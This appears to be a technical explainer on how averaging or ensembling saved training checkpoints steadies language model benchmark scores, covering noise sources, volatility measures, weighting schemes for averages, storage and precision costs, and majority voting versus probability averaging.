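# Averaging and Ensembling Checkpoints to Steady Language Model Evaluation

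## Why do benchmark scores rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints?

Checkpoint averaging and checkpoint ensembling are methods for measuring a language model's abilities more steadily during training. Both use several copies of the model, saved at different points in one training run. Averaging takes the mean of the copies' weights and tests the resulting model. Ensembling runs the copies separately and combines their answers by voting. Developers need these methods because test scores improve in the long run but rise and fall from one saved copy to the next, sometimes by more than the differences they want to detect.

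### Training steps, checkpoints and benchmarks

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts these weights to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, works out which direction each weight should move to reduce the prediction error (the loss) on that batch, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move.

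Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, studied models from LLM-jp, a Japanese project. The largest has 13 billion parameters. It trained for 494,120 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 text sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. That makes about 4.2 million tokens per step and about 2.1 trillion in all.

The learning rate usually changes during a run. In one common schedule, it rises briefly (the warmup), stays constant for most of training (the stable phase) and then falls (the decay phase). The bilingual version of LilMoo, a small Hindi model, followed this schedule (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*). Its learning rate stayed at 0.0007 and then fell to zero over the last 21,000 steps, about 12% of the training tokens.

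During training, the program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. For most of the run, LLM-jp saved one every 1,000 steps, so neighbouring checkpoints of the 13B model are about 4.2 billion training tokens apart. Developers then test checkpoints on downstream benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Examples include HumanEval's 164 programming problems and MMLU's roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

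Developers score checkpoints to see whether a run is healthy, to pick which checkpoint to keep, and to compare runs. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer choosing between two collections of training text will often train a small model on each and use the better-scoring collection for the large model. If scores swing between checkpoints, that choice can depend on when the developer compares the models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 12 pairs of models, where one model in each pair went through an extra early stage of training. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, the higher-scoring model changed in five or six of the 12 pairs when the comparison moved from the single checkpoint at step 10,000 to a mean over several checkpoints. On general downstream tasks, it did not change in any pair.

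### Noise in the weights and noise in the test

A model's score at a given checkpoint reflects how much it has learned so far, which is the long-term trend, plus some luck. The luck comes from instability in the parameters, which this report calls parameter noise, and instability in the evaluation, which it calls measurement noise. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *MaP*, as do the developers of the trillion-parameter Ling 2.0 model in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

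Parameter noise is the random part of the weights themselves. Wang and colleagues write the weights at step *t* as

$$\theta_t = \theta_t^* + \epsilon_t, \qquad E[\epsilon_t] = 0,$$

where θ* stands for the central path of training and ε for a random displacement that is zero on average. The displacement arises because a batch is only a sample of the training text. A batch that happens to be heavy in computer code pushes the weights one way, and the next batch pushes them another.

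The learning rate governs how large these displacements get. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river along its floor. During the stable phase, the steps are long, so the weights bounce between the hillsides as they drift downstream, and a checkpoint saves them wherever the last bounce left them. During the decay phase, the steps shorten and the weights settle towards the river. Wen and colleagues offer the valley as a conjecture. They prove their results for landscapes that meet certain assumptions and test the predictions on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. They study loss, so linking these bounces to changes in benchmark scores requires separate evidence.

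*Olmo 3* (2025) dropped BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, from its test suite because models usually oscillated between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. A slight shift in a model's leaning towards "yes" changes many borderline answers in the same direction at once. Adding similar questions would not remove these swings, since the new answers would shift along with the old ones.

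Measurement noise is the variation that would remain if the weights did not change. One source is sampling: language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If it solves a given problem with probability *p*, the variance of a single attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when the model succeeds half the time. Wang and colleagues extend this description to greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. The term "measurement noise" fits less well there, because fixed weights should give the same answer every time, and any randomness comes from which weights the developer happened to save.

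The choice of test questions is another source of noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) calculates that if a model solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), about 4 percentage points, because another equally good set of problems would have given a somewhat different score. With 36 questions, the 95% band widens to about ±16 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a team that ranked checkpoints on a test of that size. When the team retested on 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise, although the version that had scored best in its family still did.

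This second source has little effect on the shape of a training curve. Developers put the same questions to every checkpoint, so an unusually easy set raises the whole curve. As Sida Wang points out, a training curve therefore contains no direct evidence of how the scores would differ on other questions, and even a perfectly smooth curve can come from an unrepresentative test. But a small test makes the swings between checkpoints larger. One changed answer moves a HumanEval score by 0.6 points and an MMLU score by less than 0.01.

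The scoring rule also affects how much scores fluctuate. Exact match gives an answer 1 if it agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise. This rule adds no randomness, but a tiny change in the model's probabilities can switch an answer's score between 0 and 1. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored the same models on the same problems with the usual metric and with bits-per-byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For each metric, they calculated the ratio of signal (how widely different models' scores spread) to noise (how much one model's score varies between late checkpoints). On the mathematics benchmark Minerva MATH, the ratio was 1.9 with exact match and 88.6 with bits-per-byte. The weights were identical, so the whole difference came from the scoring. Exact match looks especially bad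 here because small models solve few of these problems outright.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, also found that graded metrics were less noisy than all-or-nothing ones on every benchmark where they compared the two. But the graded metric tracked progress less well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it rose less consistently during training than plain accuracy did.

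### Four ways to put a number on the swings

The simplest measure is mean total variation (MTV), the average absolute change in score from one checkpoint to the next. For *m* checkpoints with scores *L*₁ to *L*ₘ,

$$\text{MTV} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1} |L_{t+1} - L_t|.$$

Suppose six checkpoints score 40, 43, 41, 44, 42 and 45. Ignoring sign, the five changes between neighbouring checkpoints are 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3. They add up to 13, and dividing by 5 gives an MTV of 2.6 points.

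Kendall's tau looks only at order. Take every pair of checkpoints and ask whether the later one scored higher. If *P* pairs out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pass, and there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{4P}{n(n-1)} - 1.$$

Six checkpoints make 15 pairs. In the series above, the later checkpoint scores higher in 12 pairs and lower in the other three (43 before 41, 43 before 42 and 44 before 42), so tau is 48/30 − 1, or 0.6. A tau of 1 means that each checkpoint scored higher than all earlier ones, and a tau near 0 means that the order looks random.

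The relative standard deviation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, which lets one compare benchmarks whose typical scores differ. The six scores have a standard deviation of 1.87 and a mean of 42.5, so their relative standard deviation is 4.4%.

Three more invented series show what each of these figures leaves out. The extra column uses Heineman and colleagues' correction to total variation, which subtracts the run's net gain, here divided by the number of transitions.

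| Scores | MTV | MTV less net gain | Relative standard deviation | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 43, 41, 44, 42, 45 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.4% | 0.6 |
| 40, 41, 42, 43, 44, 45 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.4% | 1 |
| 40, 42.6, 45.2, 47.8, 50.4, 53 | 2.6 | 0 | 10.5% | 1 |
| 40, 40.3, 40.1, 40.4, 40.2, 40.5 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.5% | 0.6 |

MTV is the same for the jagged first series and for the third, which only rises. It therefore cannot distinguish volatility from fast progress unless one subtracts the gain or measures only a stretch where the trend is nearly flat. MTV also depends on checkpoint spacing, so two runs are comparable only if their developers saved checkpoints at similar intervals.

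Relative standard deviation ignores the order of the scores, so the first two series, which contain the same six numbers, both get 4.4% even though one of them has no volatility. Estimating it well also takes a fair number of checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues drew subsets from 30 late checkpoints of a 7B model, estimates from 5 checkpoints were within 100% of the full-sample value for nearly all benchmarks, but getting within 20% generally took about 20 checkpoints.

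Tau ignores the size of the swings, so the last series gets the same 0.6 as the first even though it swings a tenth as much. A low tau is also ambiguous, because it can come from a noisy test or from a model that is learning nothing. Madaan and colleagues encountered this with MMLU, where tau was 0.09 for 7B models that were still near chance after 210 billion tokens, at 25.9% on four-option questions. They then rescored the same models in a cloze format, in which the model does not see the list of options and the evaluator checks which answer text it assigns the highest probability. Tau rose to 0.95.

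The LilMoo developers used three statistics to decide which Hindi benchmarks to keep: the mean absolute change between checkpoints (the same measure as MTV), the mean score divided by its standard deviation, and a rank correlation with training steps, similar to tau. They kept Global PIQA, a test of physical common sense, because its scores rose with training even though they were among the most volatile. They dropped a film-review benchmark because its scores correlated negatively with training. MMLU also passed, although Fatimah and colleagues describe its plotted curve as erratic and the model never reached 5 points above chance on it. Passing such a screen is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is informative.

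All three measures work on scores, and scores can conceal changes in the answers. If one question goes from wrong to right while another goes from right to wrong, the total stays put. Nishida and colleagues handle this in two ways. They compute MTV on individual questions as well as on whole tasks, and they define an instability score that compares what the model actually wrote at consecutive checkpoints:

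$$\text{IS} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\bigl(1 - \text{sim}(x_i, x_{i+1})\bigr).$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the output at checkpoint *i*, and sim is the task's own scoring function, applied to two outputs instead of an output and a reference answer. With exact match, the average over a test is the share of questions on which the answer changed. The instability score does not account for correctness, so a model that steadily corrects its mistakes scores worse than one that repeats the same wrong answer for the whole run, which gets a perfect 0.

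### What the LLM-jp models did

Nishida and colleagues tested seven LLM-jp models with 0.15, 0.44, 0.98, 1.8, 3.7, 7.2 and 13 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of Japanese, English and source code. The four smallest had 1,017 checkpoints each and the three largest had 523, and the study used all of them except the random starting point. The researchers tested each checkpoint on nine categories of questions, with four worked examples in the prompt: entity linking, basic linguistic analysis, examination questions, multiple-choice questions, mathematical reasoning, machine translation, natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), question answering and reading comprehension.

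For the 13B model, scores in eight of the nine categories, all but machine translation, rose and fell throughout training, not only early on or after they had levelled off. The other model sizes behaved similarly. Some of the same researchers had seen this before in the same family of models. In a Japanese-language paper, *日本語大規模言語モデルの事前訓練過程における下流タスク性能の網羅的な分析*, Nishida, Oda and colleagues (2025) found that scores oscillated so much that they plotted six of the nine categories as moving averages over 20 checkpoints to make the trend visible.

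The 13B model's scores varied across the roughly 100 raw checkpoints (checkpoints as training left them) from the last fifth of training. The standard deviation was 2.9 points for multiple choice, 2.5 for entity linking, 2.1 for examinations, 1.2 for question answering and 0.5 for mathematical reasoning. For the overall score it was only 0.6 points, which is roughly what one would expect if the categories varied independently and partly cancelled out. The overall score can therefore be steady even when scores in individual categories vary widely.

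Some of the 2.9 points may reflect real learning. The Japanese-language study found that the larger models' multiple-choice scores rise in two stages. They jump early, when the model learns to reply with one of the options offered, then stay level until late in training, when they start to climb again as the model begins to pick the right option. This late climb adds to the standard deviation just as noise does.

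Nishida and colleagues plotted ten individual questions from each of three datasets, all scored by exact match, so each answer counts as 0 or 1. Some answers settled, but many kept flipping between right and wrong long after the early part of training. The researchers suggest that these flips add up to the task-level swings, which is plausible, though thirty questions are limited evidence for it.

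Exact match does not explain all of the fluctuation either. Entity linking and linguistic analysis use graded F1 scores, which give partial credit, yet they swung by more than 2 points. Mathematical reasoning uses exact match and was the steadiest of the eight. Translation, the smooth category, also has a graded metric (COMET, a learned measure of translation quality), so grading may help there, but it does not guarantee a smooth curve.

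Nishida and colleagues computed MTV and the instability score over the last 20% of checkpoints for multiple choice, inference and examinations, and neither measure fell consistently as model size increased. The comparison has two weaknesses. The four smaller models trained on batches half as large, so their checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, compared with about 4.2 billion for the larger models. In these three categories, the smaller models also stay on the plateau where they have learned the answer format but little else, so their scores fluctuate largely because they are guessing. The result rules out a simple rule that larger models are steadier, but it leaves open how volatility would vary with size if everything else were equal.

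### How much other randomness do late checkpoints reflect?

Randomness in a training run comes from the initial weights and the order of the training text, as well as from the last few batches. Measuring the effect of either means training the same model several times, which hardly anyone can afford at full scale. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data, and tested the intermediate checkpoints of all of them.

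Scores can move a good deal within a single training run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B model, the highest and lowest accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, differed by 1.7 percentage points. On the 1,165-question version that Madaan and colleagues used, that is about 20 questions.

For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues then compared the relative standard deviation of the final checkpoints with the noise from initialisation, the noise from data order, and the total variation over the whole run. The R² values, which measure the share of variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit on the other, were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.95 respectively. So benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more late in a run also tend to fluctuate more early in that run and differ more between repeated runs. They therefore adopted the late-checkpoint figure as their standard measure of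 noise, since it requires no extra training.

Because these correlations are taken across benchmarks, they support ranking benchmarks by noise. They do not show that the spread among late checkpoints equals the spread among repeated runs, so a developer cannot simply use the checkpoint spread as an error bar for repeated runs. The experiment also covers only one model size.

Madaan and colleagues measured the spread between runs directly at a larger size, using ten 7B models that differed only in their initial weights. Averaged over 21 points in training, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with about 10,000 questions, 0.8 on ARC Challenge, 1.1 on HumanEval, and 2.2 on COPA, which has just 100 questions. The corresponding 95% confidence intervals, which allow for a different draw of questions, were wider, at ±0.9, ±2.7, ±4.0 and ±8.3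 points respectively. Much of the gap arises because all ten models were tested on the same questions. Someone comparing two training recipes on one fixed test can therefore detect smaller differences than the intervals suggest, provided the conclusion is about that test and not the ability it is meant to measure.

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces noise only up to a point. Heineman and colleagues generated a version of AutoBencher, a synthetic benchmark, with about 30,000 questions, and its scores varied more between checkpoints than those on a 300-question sample of ARC Easy. Noise also doesn't reliably fall as models get larger. In the OLMo 2 family of open models, the relative standard deviation on ARC Challenge fell from 2.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.4% at 7 billion, and was still 1.4% at 13 billion and 32 billion. On MMLU, it was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6% and 1.2% at the same four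 sizes, from smallest to largest.

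## How are the weights of several checkpoints averaged?

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints produces a model of the same size, which developers can test like any other. They have to decide how many checkpoints to include, how far apart to space them and how much each should count.

### From saved checkpoints to a test score

Suppose a developer wants to test a model partway through training by averaging its last four checkpoints. For each weight, a program takes the mean of the values in the four checkpoints. A weight with values of 0.31, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.36 becomes 0.33. The developer runs the benchmarks on the averaged model and can then delete it. Training continues from the latest raw checkpoint, so the averaging doesn't affect it. When the next checkpoint is saved, it replaces the oldest of the four in the average.

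Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on long texts and averaged the last four checkpoints for each measurement. They call this averaging an observation mechanism. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, run the averaging as a separate process that fetches the latest checkpoints from storage, so training does not have to wait.

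The general formula, in the notation of Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, is

$$\bar\theta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} w_i\,\theta_{t-i\tau}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} w_i = 1.$$

Here θ*ₜ* is the checkpoint at step *t*, *n* is the number of checkpoints in the window and τ is the spacing. The numbers *w*ᵢ, called coefficients to distinguish them from the model's own weights, set how much each checkpoint counts.

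A window of *n* checkpoints spaced τ apart covers (*n* − 1)τ of training. Nishida and colleagues tried windows of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on the LLM-jp models. With the 13B model's usual spacing of 4.2 billion tokens, 20 checkpoints cover about 80 billion tokens, or 4% of the run. But LLM-jp saved checkpoints much more often at the start, so the 20 checkpoints ending at step 1,000 begin at step 9, when the model had learned almost nothing.

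The checkpoints must come from the same run. Each one is the result of further training on the one before, so a weight in a given position has much the same function in all of them. Two models trained separately from different starting points may use different weights for the same function, and averaging them position by position usually produces a model that works badly.

### How much should each checkpoint count?

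The simplest choice is a uniform average, in which every checkpoint counts equally. Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025, *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*) compared it with two alternatives that favour recent checkpoints. In a linearly rising average, the coefficients from oldest to newest are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on. In an exponential average, each checkpoint's coefficient is a fixed fraction of the next newer one's. Tian and colleagues added a profile called 1 − √, which imitates a schedule for lowering the learning rate.

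For five checkpoints, the coefficients are as follows. The last column shows how far the average lies behind the newest checkpoint, measured in spacings.

| Weighting | Oldest | Second | Third | Fourth | Newest | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 2.0 |
| Linearly rising | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
| Exponential, α = 0.2 | 0.122 | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.297 | 1.6 |
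| 1 − √ | 0.447 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 2.7 |

Li and colleagues give two formulas for the exponential average. The table's exponential row uses the one that makes each coefficient 0.8 times the next newer one, rescaled so that the coefficients add up to 1. The other formula builds the average step by step, mixing 20% of each new checkpoint with 80% of the average so far. If that process starts from the oldest of five checkpoints, the oldest keeps 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the total weight. A short window and a small α therefore favour the oldest checkpoint, although the method is meant to favour newer ones.

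The 1 − √ profile comes from the changes between checkpoints. Each checkpoint in the window equals the oldest one plus the changes training made between the two. Five checkpoints have four changes between them. The first change is present in every checkpoint except the oldest, so a uniform average applies it at 0.8 of its full strength, and the next three at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A uniform average thus starts from the oldest checkpoint and applies the later changes at steadily falling strength, much as a linear decay of the learning rate would shrink them.

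Tian and colleagues run this reasoning backwards. They choose the strengths *W*₁ to *W*ₖ for the *k* changes, which must never rise from one change to the next, and calculate the coefficients *c*₀ (oldest) to *c*ₖ (newest) that produce them:

$$c_0 = 1 - W_1, \qquad c_j = W_j - W_{j+1} \;\;(1 \le j < k), \qquad c_k = W_k.$$

For the 1 − √ curve and five checkpoints, *QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) sets the strengths at 1 − √0.2, 1 − √0.4, 1 − √0.6 and 1 − √0.8, which are 0.553, 0.368, 0.225 and 0.106. The curve drops most steeply at the start, from 1 to 0.553, and the size of that drop is the oldest checkpoint's large coefficient, 0.447.

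The name "1 − √" is used for different weightings. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, the oldest checkpoint counts more than four times as much as the newest. But the Korean company SK Telecom, which used a 1 − √ weighting for its A.X K2 model, describes it as giving more weight to recent checkpoints (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026), and Qiao and colleagues class it the same way. A likely explanation is that some teams apply the curve to the checkpoints' ages instead of to the changes between them. Anyone who wants to reproduce such an average therefore needs the list of coefficients.

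Wang and colleagues point out that averaging imitates a decay phase only imperfectly, because the recorded changes were made at the full learning rate. A run with a real decay phase would have passed through different weights and so made different changes. *QAM* corrects for part of this, under a simplified model of training. If the strengths fall linearly, its coefficients for five checkpoints are 0.04, 0.25, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.04, so the middle of the window counts most.

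They compared the two sets of coefficients on public checkpoints from a 3B and a 9B model. With the shortest windows (5 checkpoints for the 3B model and 10 for the 9B model), *QAM* scored lower in 21 of 36 comparisons, and the typical gap was about a third of a point. With the longest windows (15 and 40 checkpoints, each covering well over a trillion tokens), it scored higher in 29 of 36. The comparisons are far from independent because they share checkpoints and test questions, but they suggest the choice of coefficients matters more as the window gets longer.

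Other comparisons also find small differences. Tian and colleagues tested three weightings on a model with 16.3 billion parameters, using about 40 benchmarks. The highest-scoring model for each weighting averaged 64.06 overall with the 1 − √ profile, 63.95 with uniform coefficients and 63.01 with exponential ones. The 0.11-point gap between the first two comes from a single training run and is no reason to prefer 1 − √, especially since uniform coefficients scored higher in two of the five categories. Zhou and colleagues averaged eight checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model, taken 500 steps apart, and also got a lower and steadier loss with uniform coefficients than with exponential ones. Uniform averaging is therefore a reasonable default.

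### How many checkpoints, and how far apart?

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed published test of these settings. They used a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the layers contain several small networks (experts) and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model uses only about 1.3 billion of its 13 billion parameters for any one token. They varied the spacing, number and weighting of the checkpoints in turn, and compared the averaged models with the raw checkpoint at several points in training.

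The spacing test compared averages of up to ten checkpoints that were 4, 8, 16 or 32 billion tokens apart. After 204 billion tokens of training, the averages with spacings of 16 and 32 billion scored below the raw checkpoint because they included weights from a much less capable model. Ten checkpoints at a spacing of 16 billion tokens cover 144 billion tokens, so the oldest dates from when the model had seen only about 60 billion. At a spacing of 32 billion, the run had produced only six usable checkpoints, and the oldest came from even earlier. As training went on and the weights changed more slowly, the gap in scores between the four spacings narrowed.

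To test how many checkpoints to average, Li and colleagues kept the spacing at 8 billion tokens and averaged 3, 6, 10 or 15. Early in training, adding checkpoints lowered the score because the average then included checkpoints from too far back. By the end of training, the order had reversed, and averaging 3 checkpoints scored nearly a point lower than averaging 15. Li and colleagues chose 10 as a compromise between score and compute.

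At 204 billion tokens, all the weightings beat the raw checkpoint, and the average with linearly rising weights did best. An exponential average with α = 0.2 beat one with α = 0.1, which puts less weight on recent checkpoints. The differences faded later in training, and the researchers used uniform coefficients from then on.

All three results could be explained by old checkpoints doing harm while the model is changing quickly, and little harm once it has slowed down. But the first two tests changed the length of the window along with the setting under study, since ten checkpoints at twice the spacing also cover twice as much training. Tian and colleagues held the window at about 80 billion tokens and varied the number of checkpoints within it. The average of two checkpoints scored 62.77, of four 63.36, of eight 63.78 and of sixteen 63.63. Going from two checkpoints to four gained 0.6 points,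 while going from four to sixteen gained only 0.3. They conclude that the length of the window matters more than either the number of checkpoints or the spacing.

Li and colleagues also recommend spacing the checkpoints further apart for larger models. The table gives the settings they suggest or used, with ten checkpoints assumed for the mixture-of-experts models. "1.3B of 13B" means the model uses 1.3 billion of its 13 billion parameters for each token.

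| Model | Checkpoints | Spacing (tokens) | Training covered (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 0.7B of 7B | 10 | 4B | 36B |
| Mixture of experts, 1.3B of 13B | 10 | 8B | 72B |
| Mixture of experts, 10B of 100B | 10 | 80B | 720B |
| Dense, 411M | 6 | 2B | 10B |
| Dense, 2B | 6 | 5B | 25B |
| Dense, 8B | 10 | 15B | 135B |
| Dense, 70B | 10 | 40B | 360B |

The researchers connect the pattern to batch size. Larger models usually train on larger batches, so they take fewer steps per billion tokens. This is plausible, but the detailed results are for the 13B model only, and the dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, also differed in how long they had trained. The settings in the table are therefore better treated as starting points than as a general rule. A developer can check a setting with little compute by averaging the same saved checkpoints in several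 ways.

### Storage, memory and precision

Storage is the main resource that averaging requires. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 13B model takes 26 gigabytes, so a window of twenty takes 520 gigabytes. Keeping all 523 checkpoints of the LLM-jp run would take about 13.6 terabytes. A developer who has chosen a window can keep only the checkpoints inside it and delete each one as it drops out. Keeping every checkpoint takes more space but lets the developer try other windows and coefficients later.

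These figures assume that the developer stores only the model's weights. Resuming training also requires the optimiser state, such as the running averages of past gradients that the common Adam optimiser keeps for every weight. With the weights and Adam's two running averages stored at four bytes each, a 13B checkpoint takes 156 gigabytes instead of 26. Evaluation does not use the optimiser state, so averaging can ignore it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes 22 averaged models made from the model weights alone. Only the latest raw checkpoint, from which training continues, needs its optimiser state.

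The program can process the twenty checkpoints one at a time, multiplying each by its coefficient and adding it to a running sum. For a 13B model, this takes about 78 gigabytes of memory, with 52 for the sum at four bytes per weight and 26 for the current checkpoint. Working through the model in pieces takes even less. When a uniform window moves forward, the program can also update the old sum by adding the newest checkpoint and subtracting the oldest.

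The sum should be kept in higher precision than the checkpoints. Developers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. If a weight is about 0.02 in each of twenty checkpoints, the sum ends up near 0.4, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.002 apart. An addition at that point can be off by up to 0.001, or 5% of the value being added, which could easily hide the small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. In the *QAM* experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the sums in 32-bit precision and converted only the finished average to bf16.

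Averaging checkpoints takes very little compute. Adding up twenty 13B checkpoints requires about as many operations as training the model on a handful of tokens, so reading the files probably takes most of the time. Testing the averaged model takes the same amount of compute as testing any single checkpoint.

For mixture-of-experts models, SK Telecom found that averaging the router's weights along with the others worked better than leaving them out, although its description of the procedure gives no scores for the comparison. One might instead copy the router from a single checkpoint, because a small change in its weights can send a token to a different expert. Tian and colleagues provide some indirect support for averaging the router, since their averaged model spread tokens more evenly over the experts than a model that had gone through a decay phase. The busiest expert in each layer was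 on average 55% above the mean load in the averaged model, compared with 60% in the other.

### A short history

Averaging along a run is older than language models. Around 1990, David Ruppert and Boris Polyak independently showed that when an algorithm approaches a solution in noisy steps, the mean of the positions it visits can be a better estimate than the last position. Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky published a fuller analysis in 1992.

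Machine translation researchers later began averaging the last few checkpoints of a run. Yingbo Gao and colleagues re-examined this practice in 2022 and, as Nishida and colleagues note, found that it also made translation quality steadier. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging in 2018, which uses a high or cyclical learning rate and averages the weights that training passes through. Jean Kaddour's method, latest weight averaging (2022), averages a moving window of recent checkpoints while training is still under way. He applied it to BERT, an early language model, and to image recognition.

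In *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to GPT-style models. They trained models of 125 to 770 million parameters on a dataset of 9 billion tokens, and also used public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Averaging helped more when the learning rate was high and the checkpoints were far apart. ByteDance's finding that wide spacing does harm early on comes from a very different scale. The widest spacing in its test on the 13B model was 32 billion tokens, more than three times the entire dataset that Sanyal and colleagues used for their own models.

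### Averaging after the fact and averaging that changes training

Some related methods feed the average back into training or change the training schedule to suit it. Stochastic weight averaging specifies the learning rate as part of the method, and schedule-free optimisers build averaging into the updates themselves. Li and colleagues also used averaging to recover a failed run. They trained a small model at a deliberately excessive learning rate until its loss rose sharply, then averaged three checkpoints from before the failure and restarted from the result. Training then stayed stable. Tian and colleagues' full method drops the decay phase and uses the average as the finished model.

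Unlike these methods, averaging for evaluation does not affect training, so the run would be the same if the developer deleted every averaged model. The developer can therefore apply it to runs that have already finished. An exponential average updated during training also counts as averaging for evaluation, provided training never reads from it. But the developer must choose α beforehand, and cannot try another value later without saved checkpoints.

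Large developers now use averages both to follow a run and to produce the final model. While training *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and evaluated averages over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. It therefore didn't need the separate decay runs that developers otherwise use to judge a model partway through training. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it used a 500-billion-token window throughout a 20-trillion-token run. It then compared many averages, including some that took the checkpoints in reversed or random order, and chose one as the starting point for training on longer texts, so averaging affected training from then on. Choosing among many candidates by their benchmark scores favours those that scored well by chance, so the chosen average's scores on those benchmarks probably overstate its ability a little.

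SK Telecom averaged checkpoints over a much narrower window for A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them used for each token. As the last step of pretraining, it averaged six checkpoints spaced 25 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, apart and released the result as the base model. The window covers about 8 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of pretraining, compared with 2.5% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. By then, the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak and the six checkpoints were very similar. *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes the average as consistently stronger than any of the six but gives no scores beside that statement, so the size of the gain is unclear.

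## How does a checkpoint ensemble combine predictions?

A checkpoint ensemble can combine its members' answers in two basic ways. A majority vote counts their final answers, while probability averaging takes the mean of the probabilities they assign to each possible answer.

### Counting answers or averaging probabilities

Suppose five neighbouring checkpoints answer a four-option question, and B is correct. The table shows the probability that each checkpoint gives to each option.

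| Checkpoint | A | B | C | D | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.08 | A |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.10 | A |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.04 | B |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.05 | B |
| Mean | 0.290 | 0.536 | 0.100 | 0.074 | |

A wins the vote by three to two, but B has by far the highest mean probability. Checkpoints 1 to 3 ranked A first by only 4 or 5 points, while checkpoints 4 and 5 gave B a fairly high probability, and a vote ignores that difference. Averaging the probabilities doesn't always help, though, since it would give the wrong answer here if A were correct.

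Probability averaging does have a guarantee that voting lacks. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. In the example, the five checkpoints' cross-entropies average 0.70, while the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities is 0.62. As Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, explain, the same holds for any convex loss *L* (one whose curve bends upwards) and any predictions *y*₁ to *y*ₙ:

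$$L\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\right) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i).$$

Accuracy is not convex, so there is no such guarantee that the ensemble will pick the right option more often.

### Ties

In a window of two checkpoints, every disagreement is a tie. If ties go to the newer checkpoint, the ensemble repeats that checkpoint's answers and the curve gets no steadier. If ties are broken by coin toss, the ensemble's expected score is exactly the mean of the two checkpoints' scores. Nishida and colleagues used the same windows for voting as for averaging but did not give a tie rule, so their results for windows with an even number of checkpoints are hard to reproduce exactly.

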